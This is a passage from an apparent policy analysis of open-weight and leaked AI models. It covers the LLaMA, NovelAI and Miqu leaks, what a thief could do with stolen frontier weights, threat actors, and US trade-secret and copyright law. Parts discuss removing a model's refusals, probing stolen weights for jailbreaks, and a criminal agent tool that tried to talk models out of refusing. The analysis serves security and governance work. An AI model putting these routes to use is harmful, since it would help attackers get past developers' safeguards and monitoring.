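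RUSI observes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. This is weak evidence that criminals aren't using open models, and so a weak reason to leave hosts alone. Companies with closed models look for misuse and publish what they find. In July, for instance, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT. A host of open models that keeps no prompts has much less to report.

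The case for imposing duties on hosts is strongest for the largest models, because hobbyists and most criminal groups can reach them only through a host. It is much weaker for a model that fits on a gaming card, since anyone who dislikes the rules can download the model and run it themselves. Rules for hosts would also hardly affect a state with its own data centres, or a group rich enough to rent machines and run K3 itself.

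## Leaked models that gained a public following

Moonshot AI wanted outsiders to work on Kimi K3 and helped them do it. In a public leak, outsiders get the weights against the developer's wishes, so leaks can show whether an ecosystem can form without the developer's consent. Three cases have enough of a public record to be useful: Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, an image model from the small company NovelAI in 2022, and a Mistral AI language model known as Miqu in 2024.

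### LLaMA reaches a laptop in eight days

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published a paper and the code for running the model, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that banned commercial use. On 3 March, somebody shared a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Within two days, the programmer Shawn Presser had posted a script that downloaded all four sizes in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours for the torrent. Presser, writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, put the total at 235 GB, the expected size for 117 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The script used a private download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had accidentally left it in the torrent. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours later, but Presser had the files copied to another server and the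 script kept working.

Many early users were disappointed with the model's answers. On 7 March, Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code for picking each next token, and pointed people to a better version. At least one user had already identified the problem. That user was running the 65-billion-parameter model, compressed to 8 bits, on a single A100 rented for $1.50 an hour, and thought its output was at least as good as that of OpenAI's davinci model.

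Georgi Gerganov released the first version of llama.cpp on 10 March. By the next day, eight days after the leak, Willison had the smallest LLaMA running on his MacBook, using Gerganov's script to compress it to 4 GB. A day later, someone got it to run on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though at ten seconds per token it was too slow to be useful.

LLaMA was still awkward to use, because Meta had trained it only to continue text. Someone who wanted a poem about pandas had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model carry on, as Willison (2023) explains in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. The Stanford team had paid less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples of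 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100s for under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had made Alpaca themselves, but the result suggested that the fine-tuning had worked.

Other versions followed quickly. By 16 March, Replicate, a hosting company, had published instructions for recreating Alpaca. GPT4All came out in late March. It used 800,000 examples and came as a 3.9 GB file with ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux. A group of university researchers released Vicuna at about the same time and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers. With ChatGPT set at 100%, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, according to a chart that Willison reproduced.

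The chart comes from an internal memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher called the grading method "suspect" but still thought Vicuna was materially better than the earlier versions. The memo is useful for understanding the mood at the time but less reliable on dates, since it puts llama.cpp's debut on a MacBook a week late.

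### Meta's response

Meta began sending takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March, and the site complied. One request concerned an application on the site, not just a set of weights. In *Legal issue(s)*, the staff member osanseviero relayed this request and asked both Meta and the application's owner to comment in public. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Hugging Face's chief executive also warned users not to upload the weights.

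On 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to remove Presser's script. The company claimed that most copies of the script's repository also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. That number roughly indicates how many people took an interest in just over two weeks, though copying a repository takes one click and many of these people may never have run the model.

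The takedowns removed copies of the weights and ways to get them, but they didn't stop people from building on the model. GPT4All and Vicuna both came out after GitHub acted on the takedown notice it received. That notice didn't mention llama.cpp, which contains no weights.

Meta continued to support openness in general after the leak. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process but that it stood by its approach. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.*, reported that Meta wouldn't give up its open research. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask what Meta had done to assess the risks and track the model's use. They questioned whether "leak" was the right word, since Meta should have expected the model to spread (US Senate letter, 2023). Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama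 2 for anyone to download and allowed many commercial uses.

### What needed the leaked file

The memo that Patel and Ahmad published attributes much of that spring's progress to the leaked weights. The leak does seem to have increased the number of people involved, but some of the work could have gone ahead without it. Meta's paper and code explained the architecture, so Gerganov didn't have to reconstruct it from the leaked weights. In April, Together AI used the paper to start rebuilding LLaMA's training data, which the leak didn't contain.

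Researchers could also get the weights lawfully. Taori and colleagues don't explain how they got theirs, but they thank Meta for releasing the model, and Meta meant to approve researchers like these Stanford academics. Alpaca could probably have been built without the torrent, as could BasedGPT, a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the online school DeepLearning.AI, reports that BasedGPT's maker, the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately.

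The leak had more effect on who could use the results. Stanford published Alpaca's training data and recipe immediately, but held back the weights while it consulted Meta. According to the European Open Source AI Index, it later released them only as a difference from LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.42 in LLaMA and 0.45 in Alpaca, the published file contained 0.03, and anyone with LLaMA could add that to 0.42 to recover Alpaca's weight. The file was useless without LLaMA, but it worked equally well with a copy from Meta or from the torrent, so the work of authorised researchers also helped people with unauthorised copies. Adapters had the same effect, because people could share them without including LLaMA's own weights.

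Many of the methods also worked on other models. Within a week of llama.cpp's release, Nouamane Tazi had adapted it to BLOOM, a model family that anyone had been able to download since July 2022. Willison described how Databricks used Alpaca's training data to make GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released in 2021, feel much more like ChatGPT. By the end of March, Gerganov's software also supported Cerebras-GPT, a new family under a permissive licence.

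People could have done much the same work on lawful models, since BLOOM had been available for eight months and GPT-J for nearly two years, but the rush to do it came only after LLaMA leaked. The main reason was probably LLaMA's quality. Meta claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and people had wanted to run something that good at home. The leak let them do so months before Llama 2 came out. It may also have influenced Llama 2's terms, because Meta saw how much unpaid work outsiders would do on its models, but that is speculation.

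### NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. Its image model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had released openly in August 2022. The model's weights leaked along with some of the company's own code, by most accounts in October 2022.

The clearest evidence of what outsiders did with the leaked NovelAI model is a takedown notice. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022), the company behind NovelAI, complained to GitHub about a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained code from the company's servers. Anlatan said it had caught this user distributing its model and code twice. The repository's name included "lowvram", so its owner had presumably repackaged the model for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan also listed 23 copies made by other users. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names. The other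 seven had "ImageAI", as did the original by then, which suggests that its owner had renamed it to be less conspicuous.

A couple of dozen repositories is a small following, but NovelAI's weights may also survive inside other people's models, which would matter more. An anonymous commenter on Lemmy, a discussion site, says that most anime-style models from one generation of Stable Diffusion were based on NovelAI's, and that further mixing and training hid their origin. This is plausible, because a merged model doesn't come with a record of its source models unless somebody writes one. But the commenter gives no evidence and gets the year of the leak wrong.

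In a Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, a user quotes a complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about leaked weight files, apparently to suggest that the anime model Anything V3.0 was illegal. Another user dismisses the post as spam. Neither shows that Anything V3.0 contained NovelAI's weights. Someone with both files could compare them directly, which would be far stronger evidence than anyone's recollection.

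### Miqu

*Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024) reports that an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral itself of covertly leaking the model, since the company was known for releasing models with little publicity, while others suspected an employee or a customer.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantized and carried a hidden watermark of its origin.

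The quantization made the leak easier to use. LLaMA's users had waited a week for llama.cpp, but Miqu seems to have arrived in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, with an architecture close to Llama 2's. Most people who could run a compressed Llama 2 could presumably run Miqu on the first day. At 4 bits, its weights take up 35 GB, which is too much for a gaming card, but a well-equipped PC can hold them in ordinary memory. One user reported in *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, that it ran without a GPU on a $30-a-month server and answered short queries in under a minute.

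The compression also made Miqu harder to fine-tune. Users in the same discussion said people had already converted the file back to 16 bits several times, and one noted that the converted copies could be trained. Another noted that these copies weren't the same as the originals. If compression has rounded 0.42 to 0.375, converting the file back gives 0.375 with more digits. Several people begged Mensch for the original weights, and some told him refusing was now pointless.

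Mistral seems to have taken the leak in good humour. Mensch apparently began the discussion with a proposed edit to the model's page, suggesting only that the uploader "might consider attribution". One participant said Mistral had let the model stay up.

The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had released openly, in most early tests by users. In one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4. These were quick tests by enthusiastic users, so Miqu's exact rank is doubtful.

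### Public or permitted?

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | October 2022 | March 2023 | January 2024 |
| Form | weights and company code | 16-bit weights | compressed weights |
| Architecture | Stable Diffusion, already public | public, with Meta's code | Llama 2, already public |
| Largest size | about 1 billion parameters | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Against lawful alternatives | probably better at anime | clearly better | similar to Mixtral or better |
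| Developer's response | takedowns | takedowns, then an open successor | let it stay up |

None of the three developers agreed to the release, but outsiders still worked on all three models in public. They needed a file that anyone could get and a place to compare notes. The developers' objections made some copies harder to find and probably deterred companies, but they didn't stop individuals. Whether an ecosystem forms therefore seems to depend more on whether a model is public than on whether its developer permitted the release.

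These three cases can't show how often a leak leads to shared work. They are known because they attracted a following, and if other models leaked without attracting one, there would be little record of them.

Two of the three developers also allowed some use of their models. Meta had licensed LLaMA to researchers, whose work then helped everyone else, and Mistral tolerated Miqu. Only Anlatan seems to have opposed its leak throughout, and its model has the weakest evidence of a following. The claim that people will build on a model despite its developer's opposition therefore rests mostly on LLaMA, though Meta opposed only the copying.

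Both leaked language models soon had lawful replacements. Llama 2 arrived four and a half months after the LLaMA torrent, and people who had been working with the leaked model could switch to a permitted one with almost the same architecture. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 less than three months after Miqu appeared. It isn't clear whether volunteers would keep maintaining a leaked model for years if no lawful replacement appeared.

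### A frontier model of 2026

A much larger leak would still spread easily as a file. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, nearly seven times as much as all four LLaMA models. They would take about 11 hours to download at the speed of Presser's script and about 39 hours at the speed of the original torrent. People would also have a strong reason to want a leaked American model, since the leading closed American models got much further than K3 in the simulated network attack run by UK AISI and CAISI.

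Finding people to do the work would be harder. In 2023, the people most willing to ignore Meta's licence were hobbyists, who owned machines that could run the model. The Google memo argued that licences constrained individuals less than companies, partly because prosecuting individuals was impractical. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA cost about $100 and took an evening. Hardly any hobbyists could even load a model with trillions of parameters. For K3, the essential work came from the vLLM team, chip makers and inference providers, with Moonshot's help. These organisations have known addresses and business partners, and few of them would openly adapt their products to a model stolen from another company. Individuals could still contribute code, but they would struggle to test it.

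Meta had published everything needed to run LLaMA except the weights, which then leaked. Developers of closed models publish much less about their designs, so volunteers with a leaked copy might have to work out the architecture themselves, unless the leak included the company's code, as NovelAI's did.

LLaMA had not been trained to refuse requests, so outsiders only had to teach it to follow instructions. The senators complained that, unlike ChatGPT, it would write a note from someone posing as a relative in trouble to ask for money. With a 2026 model, outsiders would probably have to remove the refusals too, and they would need machines that can hold the weights.

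Some of a giant model's ability could still reach people with ordinary computers. A group with enough hardware could run the model and publish a large set of its answers for others to use in fine-tuning small models, much as Stanford did with text-davinci-003. The small models would gain only part of its ability. Even Alpaca, which did well in its makers' comparison with text-davinci-003, seemed to invent facts more often than that model. Stanford needed only a paid OpenAI account to collect its examples, so a leaked copy would mainly let people collect answers that the developer would have blocked or that would have got their accounts banned.

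The three cases are a much better guide to what would happen if a smaller model leaked. If the model were a strong closed one with 30 billion parameters and a familiar design, hobbyists could compress it, strip its safeguards and fine-tune it at home, using better tools than they had in 2023. This would probably take them days rather than weeks, and a takedown would have little effect on anyone who had already downloaded the model.

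## Whether public tools would serve a secretly held stolen model

A thief who keeps a model secret can't ask for help with it on a public forum, but may not lose much by staying quiet, because the programs people use to run, compress and retrain open models are free to download. The argument is that serving engines, quantization, fine-tuning and refusal removal are general, public methods, so someone who steals a model's weights can use them just as the holder of an open model can.

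There is no public account of a thief trying to use public tools on a secretly held stolen model, and SecurityWeek points out that an advanced attacker could copy weights and misuse them without anyone noticing. The best available evidence is how well the tools work with public models.

The US think tank RAND (2024) similarly argues that someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a thief would avoid nearly all of the expense. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), goes further, saying that a frontier model's weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable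 capability" without further research.

"Immediate" seems too strong for the weights alone, given how much work Kimi K3 took even with Moonshot's help.

### What the weights reveal about the design

Alibaba's Qwen3.8, an open mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, illustrates what a thief could and couldn't learn from a weight file. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang engine, describes layers with 512 experts to choose from and one more that always runs. A thief could count the experts from the weights, but couldn't tell from them that the model uses ten of the 512 for each token, because that number is a setting rather than a weight.

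Other settings are just as hard to see. llama.cpp's *qwen35moe.cpp*, the code that loads a related Qwen model, reads a list of them from a description stored with the weights. An engineer could probably recover some of these from the sizes of the grids, but others, such as a small constant that the model adds in one calculation to avoid dividing by zero, don't affect those sizes.

A thief can test a guess about the model's settings by running ordinary text through it, since the model should predict the next word better with the right settings. If there are six settings with five plausible values each, the thief needs at most 30 trials when each setting can be tested separately, but up to 15,625 when the output is nonsense until all six are right. If the developer invented a new formula, the thief may not think to try it.

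In the LessWrong forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a commenter guessed that getting stolen weights working could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the architecture was new. The commenter added that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of effort to get working even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. Banerjee's self-described hasty blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, assumes that the weights reveal the architecture. A reader replied that this depends on the file, because a bare list of numbers reveals less than a saved model object from PyTorch, a toolkit many developers use to build models.

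The upper end of the commenter's range would require a design with many new components and a thief who knew nothing about them. Open models, at least, mostly recombine known components. Raschka shows in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Arcee's Trinity model mixes two kinds of attention in the same ratio as Olmo 3, treats word positions much as SmolLM3 does, and uses a gate similar to one in Qwen3-Next. If closed developers borrow as freely, public code would work for much of a stolen model. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because closed developers don't publish their designs.

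The thief would also need the tokenizer. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have published the tokenizer, and the thief could open a paid account to compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the developer's version. Neither is possible with a model the developer has never released.

### The tools one at a time

| Tool | What it needs besides the weights | With an undisclosed design |
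|---|---|---|
| Simple quantization | nothing | works, but nothing can run the result yet |
| Quantization tuned on sample text | a running model | has to wait for a working engine |
| Serving engine | architecture, settings, tokenizer, prompt format | needs new code for the model |
| Fast kernels | the exact calculation and the type of chip | existing ones may fit; if not, the model runs slowly or not at all |
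| Fine-tuning | a running model, more memory, training code | needs the same rebuilding as the engine, and sometimes more |
| Refusal removal | a running model | has to wait for a working engine |
| Agent software | a running model behind a standard interface | works once the engine does |

Only simple quantization can be done with the weights alone, because it rounds each block of numbers regardless of how the model uses them. Better methods run sample text through the model to find the weights where rounding does the most harm, so they need a working copy. Even a simple conversion to GGUF needs a script that can identify the model's parts.

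The serving engine is the bottleneck because nearly everything else depends on it. According to the documentation for vLLM, one such engine, adding a model is considerably easier if it resembles one already supported, and harder if it includes a new operation, such as a new kind of attention. Many language models now load automatically through Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, but this helps a thief only if the library includes the stolen model's design or the thief has written the missing code.

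Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released openly in September 2025, shows how much a new design can delay an engine's support for a model and slow the model once it runs. vLLM (2025) announced full support on 11 September, when llama.cpp had none. *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter that follows llama.cpp, reported that the model would need new GPU kernels and conversion scripts, probably months of specialised work. About twelve weeks after the vLLM announcement, the model ran in llama.cpp, but a later issue of the newsletter reported that it was slow on some graphics cards because the software still sent certain operations to the CPU.

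The change log for llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next* is mostly a long list of corrections, some written with another contributor. One entry reads "BROKEN: chunking", and in another a programmer asks whether someone has transposed a matrix of results. These programmers could look up the model's design and compare their output with that of a working version, but a thief without the developer's code could not do either.

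Volunteers took twelve weeks working in their spare time, though, so that isn't a good estimate of how long a thief would need. A full-time team might have finished much sooner. A thief could also choose vLLM, where models are written in PyTorch and so probably take less time to write than in llama.cpp.

The work on Qwen3-Next also made later models easier to support. Other programmers wrote a faster kernel for its new kind of attention on Apple's chips, and llama.cpp's *llama : enable chunked fused GDN path* shows that the kernel also handles KDA, the variant that Moonshot uses. A thief whose stolen model used either kind could use that kernel instead of writing one. But the kernel accepts only certain sizes, so a model with an unusual size would need changes to the code. Public kernels are general-purpose only within limits like these, which programmers set with public models in mind.

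Fine-tuning a model requires everything that running it requires, plus a way to work out how each weight should change. If the model uses a new operation, a thief may have to write code for training as well as for running it. Training also takes more memory than running, although adapters reduce the difference.

Removing a model's refusals requires a working copy of the model but, at least in principle, no help from its developer. People have tested the methods mainly on open models, but a capable team that can run a stolen model should be able to weaken its refusals.

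System-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers, so a thief doesn't have to remove them. Tse and colleagues note that companies selling access to a model can also add watermarks or other markers as it produces output, and that someone running a copy can leave these out.

Agent software is the easiest to reuse. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a criminal attack tool that Symantec, a security company, caught when the tool contacted a decoy AI server. The tool's request gave the model about 74 functions, including scanning for targets and stealing databases, and told it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The tool could work with many different models because most AI software uses the same interface as OpenAI's service. A stolen model served through that interface could presumably operate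 the tool too, if the model was good enough at calling functions.

### Help that doesn't reach a secret holder

A thief can install every update to the inference engine vLLM, including repairs that volunteers made for other models. But nobody else will repair the code that handles the stolen model, or warn the thief about settings that corrupt its output without an error message. The thief has to keep that code in a private copy of the engine and may have to adapt it whenever the public version changes.

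A thief cannot use other people's fine-tunes on a stolen model, because each works only with the model it was made for. The thief could still train the stolen model on published fine-tuning data, such as Alpaca's, but would have to do the training and check the result.

The thief also has to compress the model and test the compressed version without other users' reports. The thief has no inference provider to take the extra work when their own machines are full, and no company like Inferact to speed the model up.

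But a thief can do without much of what the ecosystem produces. A thief with one cluster needs only one recipe and one good compressed file, not the many files a public model may have or the recipes volunteers write for dozens of kinds of machine. Missing out on this public work is therefore a smaller loss than its volume suggests, at least for a thief who can solve each problem once.

### What may come with the weights

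One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that anyone who can steal a model's weights can very likely steal part of the code too, after which working out the architecture isn't very hard. Another suggests that when knowledgeable people talk about stealing weights, they may also mean the other necessary parts, which would explain the confident tone of the RAND reports.

RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much smaller and more people need to know it. An engineer could leave with it memorized. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the same of many of a developer's methods, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with OpenAI's practices say anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details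 of many projects. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and will keep strengthening its defences.

Where the theft happens probably matters a good deal. A machine serving customers must have both the weights and software that can run them, so an intruder there could copy both. A storage system might hold the weights and little else. Stolen code can also be hard to run elsewhere, since it may depend on other internal programs or on chips the thief doesn't own.

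Even a complete copy of the model and its engine may leave out some of what the developer knows about using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the insights that can be crucial to a model's full value include the software around it and methods for getting better answers from it. This is in some tension with their claim that the weights alone are enough. A thief with only the weights and a working engine would have a capable model, but it might not do long tasks as well as the developer's product.

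### A state, a criminal group and an insider

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Knowledge of a field such as biology affects what a thief does with a model once it is running, and the other five factors largely determine whether they can get it running. The table, which is entirely inference, lists what is most likely to stop each thief.

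| Thief | Very large model, weights alone | Very large model, with code and documents | 30-billion-parameter model, familiar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with engineers and accelerators | working out the design | accelerators, for wide use only | nothing much |
| Criminal group | accelerators and specialists | accelerators | perhaps some skill |
| Lone insider | accelerators | accelerators | nothing much |

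A state can pay a team to spend months reconstructing a model's design. The work may be harder if the state relies on its own chips. vLLM-Kunlun's *New Model Adaptation Manual*, a guide to running models on the Chinese company Baidu's Kunlun chips, rates the effort as minimal for a model that vLLM already supports and high for a new architecture. It rates the effort highest for models that handle images as well as text, as most leading closed models do. A state that wanted only help with hacking might need to run only the text part.

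Delay also reduces the model's value to a state. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If reconstruction takes three months, the state loses a quarter to a half of that lead before it gets a useful answer from the model.

Once the model works, the number of accelerators limits how widely the state can use it. RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens seems to be the cost on busy machines. One user's figures for K3 suggest that each token can cost about nine times as much on a nearly idle cluster. A state could keep its machines busy with thousands of tasks, but a small circle of analysts would probably leave them idle for much of the day.

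Some models also need a lot of computation for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers stop enlarging their training runs and instead let models reason for longer. He gives a rough rule, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten in computing power:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

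By this rule, if a thief can use only a hundredth of the developer's computation per task, the stolen model performs as though it had been trained with about a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. He adds that a thief who used the model as heavily as people use today's leading models would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved in training. A thief with a few valuable targets needn't run it on that scale. But two thieves with the same file could end up with quite different capabilities, depending on how much computation each can use.

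**The criminal group.** Criminals already steal computing power. Help Net Security reports that the operators of the captured attack tool looked for other people's running models, which gave them free computation and spared them account bans. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that criminal and state-linked groups have also broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. So a group doesn't have to own accelerators. A very large model is harder to run this way, because it needs many accelerators with fast links between them for as long as the work lasts. Scattered hijacked servers of the kind that may be good enough for mining cryptocurrency won't hold a model the size of K3.

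Such a group could more easily buy access from underground sellers. According to the same summary, they offer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200-a-month subscription to $6, and some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The buyer still faces refusals and monitoring, and the attack tool's instructions included a long attempt to talk the model out of refusing. Stolen weights would remove the monitoring, but for most fraud and hacking, avoiding it is probably not worth the trouble of running a giant model.

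With a stolen 30-billion-parameter model of a familiar design, the criminal group is in nearly the same position as a state. A good PC can run the model at 4-bit precision, and public tools already support its design. The claim that theft forfeits little is nearly correct in this case.

An insider who helped build the model may know its design, settings and common faults, and so may need less help from strangers than a state would. But the insider would lack the hardware to run it. For a model the size of K3, the accelerators cost about half a million dollars to buy, and renting them leaves records. Even with the accelerators, the insider would have to keep the system running and find a use for it alone.

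An insider's knowledge is most useful to someone with hardware. A state that gets the weights from an engineer who can also explain them avoids the delay of working out how to use them. Together, the state and the engineer have almost everything they need except enough accelerators for wide use.

### Reasons to keep, sell or publish the weights

A state has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is a model that its developer hasn't released, especially one that speeds up AI research, because it could help a country that is behind catch up. Telling anyone about the theft would give the developer a reason to tighten its security, which might prevent a second theft. It would also damage the state's diplomatic relations.

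Holding a closed model's weights may help a thief use the developer's own service. Bengio and colleagues write that malicious people may be able to study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A thief could study the closed model itself, find requests that get past its trained refusals, and then try them through an ordinary account. The developer's filters might still catch those requests. If the requests worked, the thief would need much less hardware, but only as long as the developer didn't know about the theft.

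Sharing the stolen model with allies brings in more engineers and machines, but each ally can copy the weights. Selling it carries the same risk. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts the weights are worth that much when open models are only a few months behind. He also expects few buyers.

Selling access to a stolen model looks like an even worse option for the thief. The developer runs more machines at a lower cost per customer, so it can undercut the thief's price. Banerjee suggests training a model to react to a secret phrase, so that the developer could recognise it by typing the phrase into a suspicious service. The same check would work on published weights.

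That leaves publication, which Banerjee expects mainly from people who believe that models should be free. A thief might also publish out of spite, for attention, or because no buyer appeared. Another reason to publish the weights is that strangers may then do the work that the thief couldn't, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. But the theft has then become a public leak, and the thief can no longer limit who uses the model.

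Stolen hacking tools have already made the same move from secret use to publication. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that was using tools from the Equation Group, the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, by March 2016. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links the espionage group to China. The group wrote its own program to deliver one of the tools and introduced a much better version six months later. It never used the Equation Group's framework for managing the tools, presumably because it didn't have it. Symantec found attacks only in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam.

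Another group, the Shadow Brokers, offered a collection of Equation Group tools to the highest bidder in August 2016 and published a large final batch the following April. Many attackers rushed to use them. One tool helped spread the WannaCry ransomware in May 2017, and Axios estimates that WannaCry and the NotPetya attack each caused billions of dollars in damage. Buckeye's earlier use became public only in 2019, three years after it began.

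Buckeye may not have stolen the tools, since Symantec thinks it could have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an attack. Either way, Buckeye was a skilled group that worked alone, made up for the missing parts itself and attacked few known targets. Publication, by contrast, gave the tools to people who could never have obtained them otherwise. A small stolen model might well spread in the same way, but a very large one would spread less easily because, unlike the published hacking tools, it wouldn't run on ordinary computers.

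## Legal exposure and stigma as limits on spread

When a thief publishes stolen weights, most people who download them will have had no part in the theft. Some still face legal risk, mainly companies and people who work under their own names. American law matters most because the leading closed developers and most of the relevant cases are American.

### Trade secrets and computer crime

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Almost any technical information can qualify if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The unpublished weights of a commercial model easily fit this definition.

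The requirement of reasonable measures defeats some claims. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by a woman who said OpenAI had taken ideas she had developed in its public AI tool. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A developer whose weights were stolen would have a much stronger case, though perhaps not if it had left them on an unprotected server.

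Liability for stealing a trade secret extends beyond the thief to anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the secret when they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. A company that sold access to a model widely reported as stolen would struggle to claim ignorance. A court can order the company to stop and to pay damages, and can triple those damages if the conduct was wilful and malicious.

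It is harder to prove that a company knew it was getting secrets when new employees may have brought them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI lost because it hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. Apple's suit against OpenAI is more specific. It alleges that a former executive told job candidates to bring real parts to their interviews, according to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports lawyers' view that AI companies use such suits partly because their technology has little other legal protection.

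Stealing a trade secret is also a crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 10 years in prison for ordinary theft and 15 for theft that benefits a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for copying confidential files about AI chips and software. The ordinary offence also covers people who knowingly receive a stolen secret, but only if they intend someone other than the owner to profit from it. A hobbyist who runs a leaked model out of curiosity is probably not covered.

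The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into a computer to get information. It covers an intruder who takes the weights, but not someone who later downloads them from a public site. It may also not cover an insider, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break this law by misusing information they were allowed to access. An engineer who stole weight files they had permission to open would more likely face trade-secret charges.

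### Whether a secret survives publication

In 1999 a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs spread across the web within months. The industry group behind the encryption sued Andrew Bunner, one of the people who had posted the program, for revealing its trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court declined to bar him from posting it, because the information was probably no longer secret by the time the group asked for an order against him. The court added that a sufficiently obscure or brief posting doesn't necessarily destroy a trade secret.

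No court seems to have decided whether model weights stop being a trade secret once they are widely known. If one applied that rule, a leaked model's popularity would affect its legal status. A developer that got an obscure upload removed within an hour might still have a secret, but after 100,000 downloads it probably wouldn't. The thief would remain liable, and so might the people who made the first conversions, but people who found the model a year later might be free to use it. Trade-secret law is therefore most useful to a developer in the first days of a leak, before the model is widely downloaded.

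### Copyright in weights

Trade-secret law is a poor tool for getting a file removed from a site like Hugging Face. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) doesn't count as intellectual property law for this purpose. In 2018 a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed a DTSA claim against the employer-review site Glassdoor for this reason. A company that ran a stolen model and sold its answers would have much less protection, because the company itself would be using the secret.

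Developers therefore rely on copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a site avoids liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice, which doesn't require a court order. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

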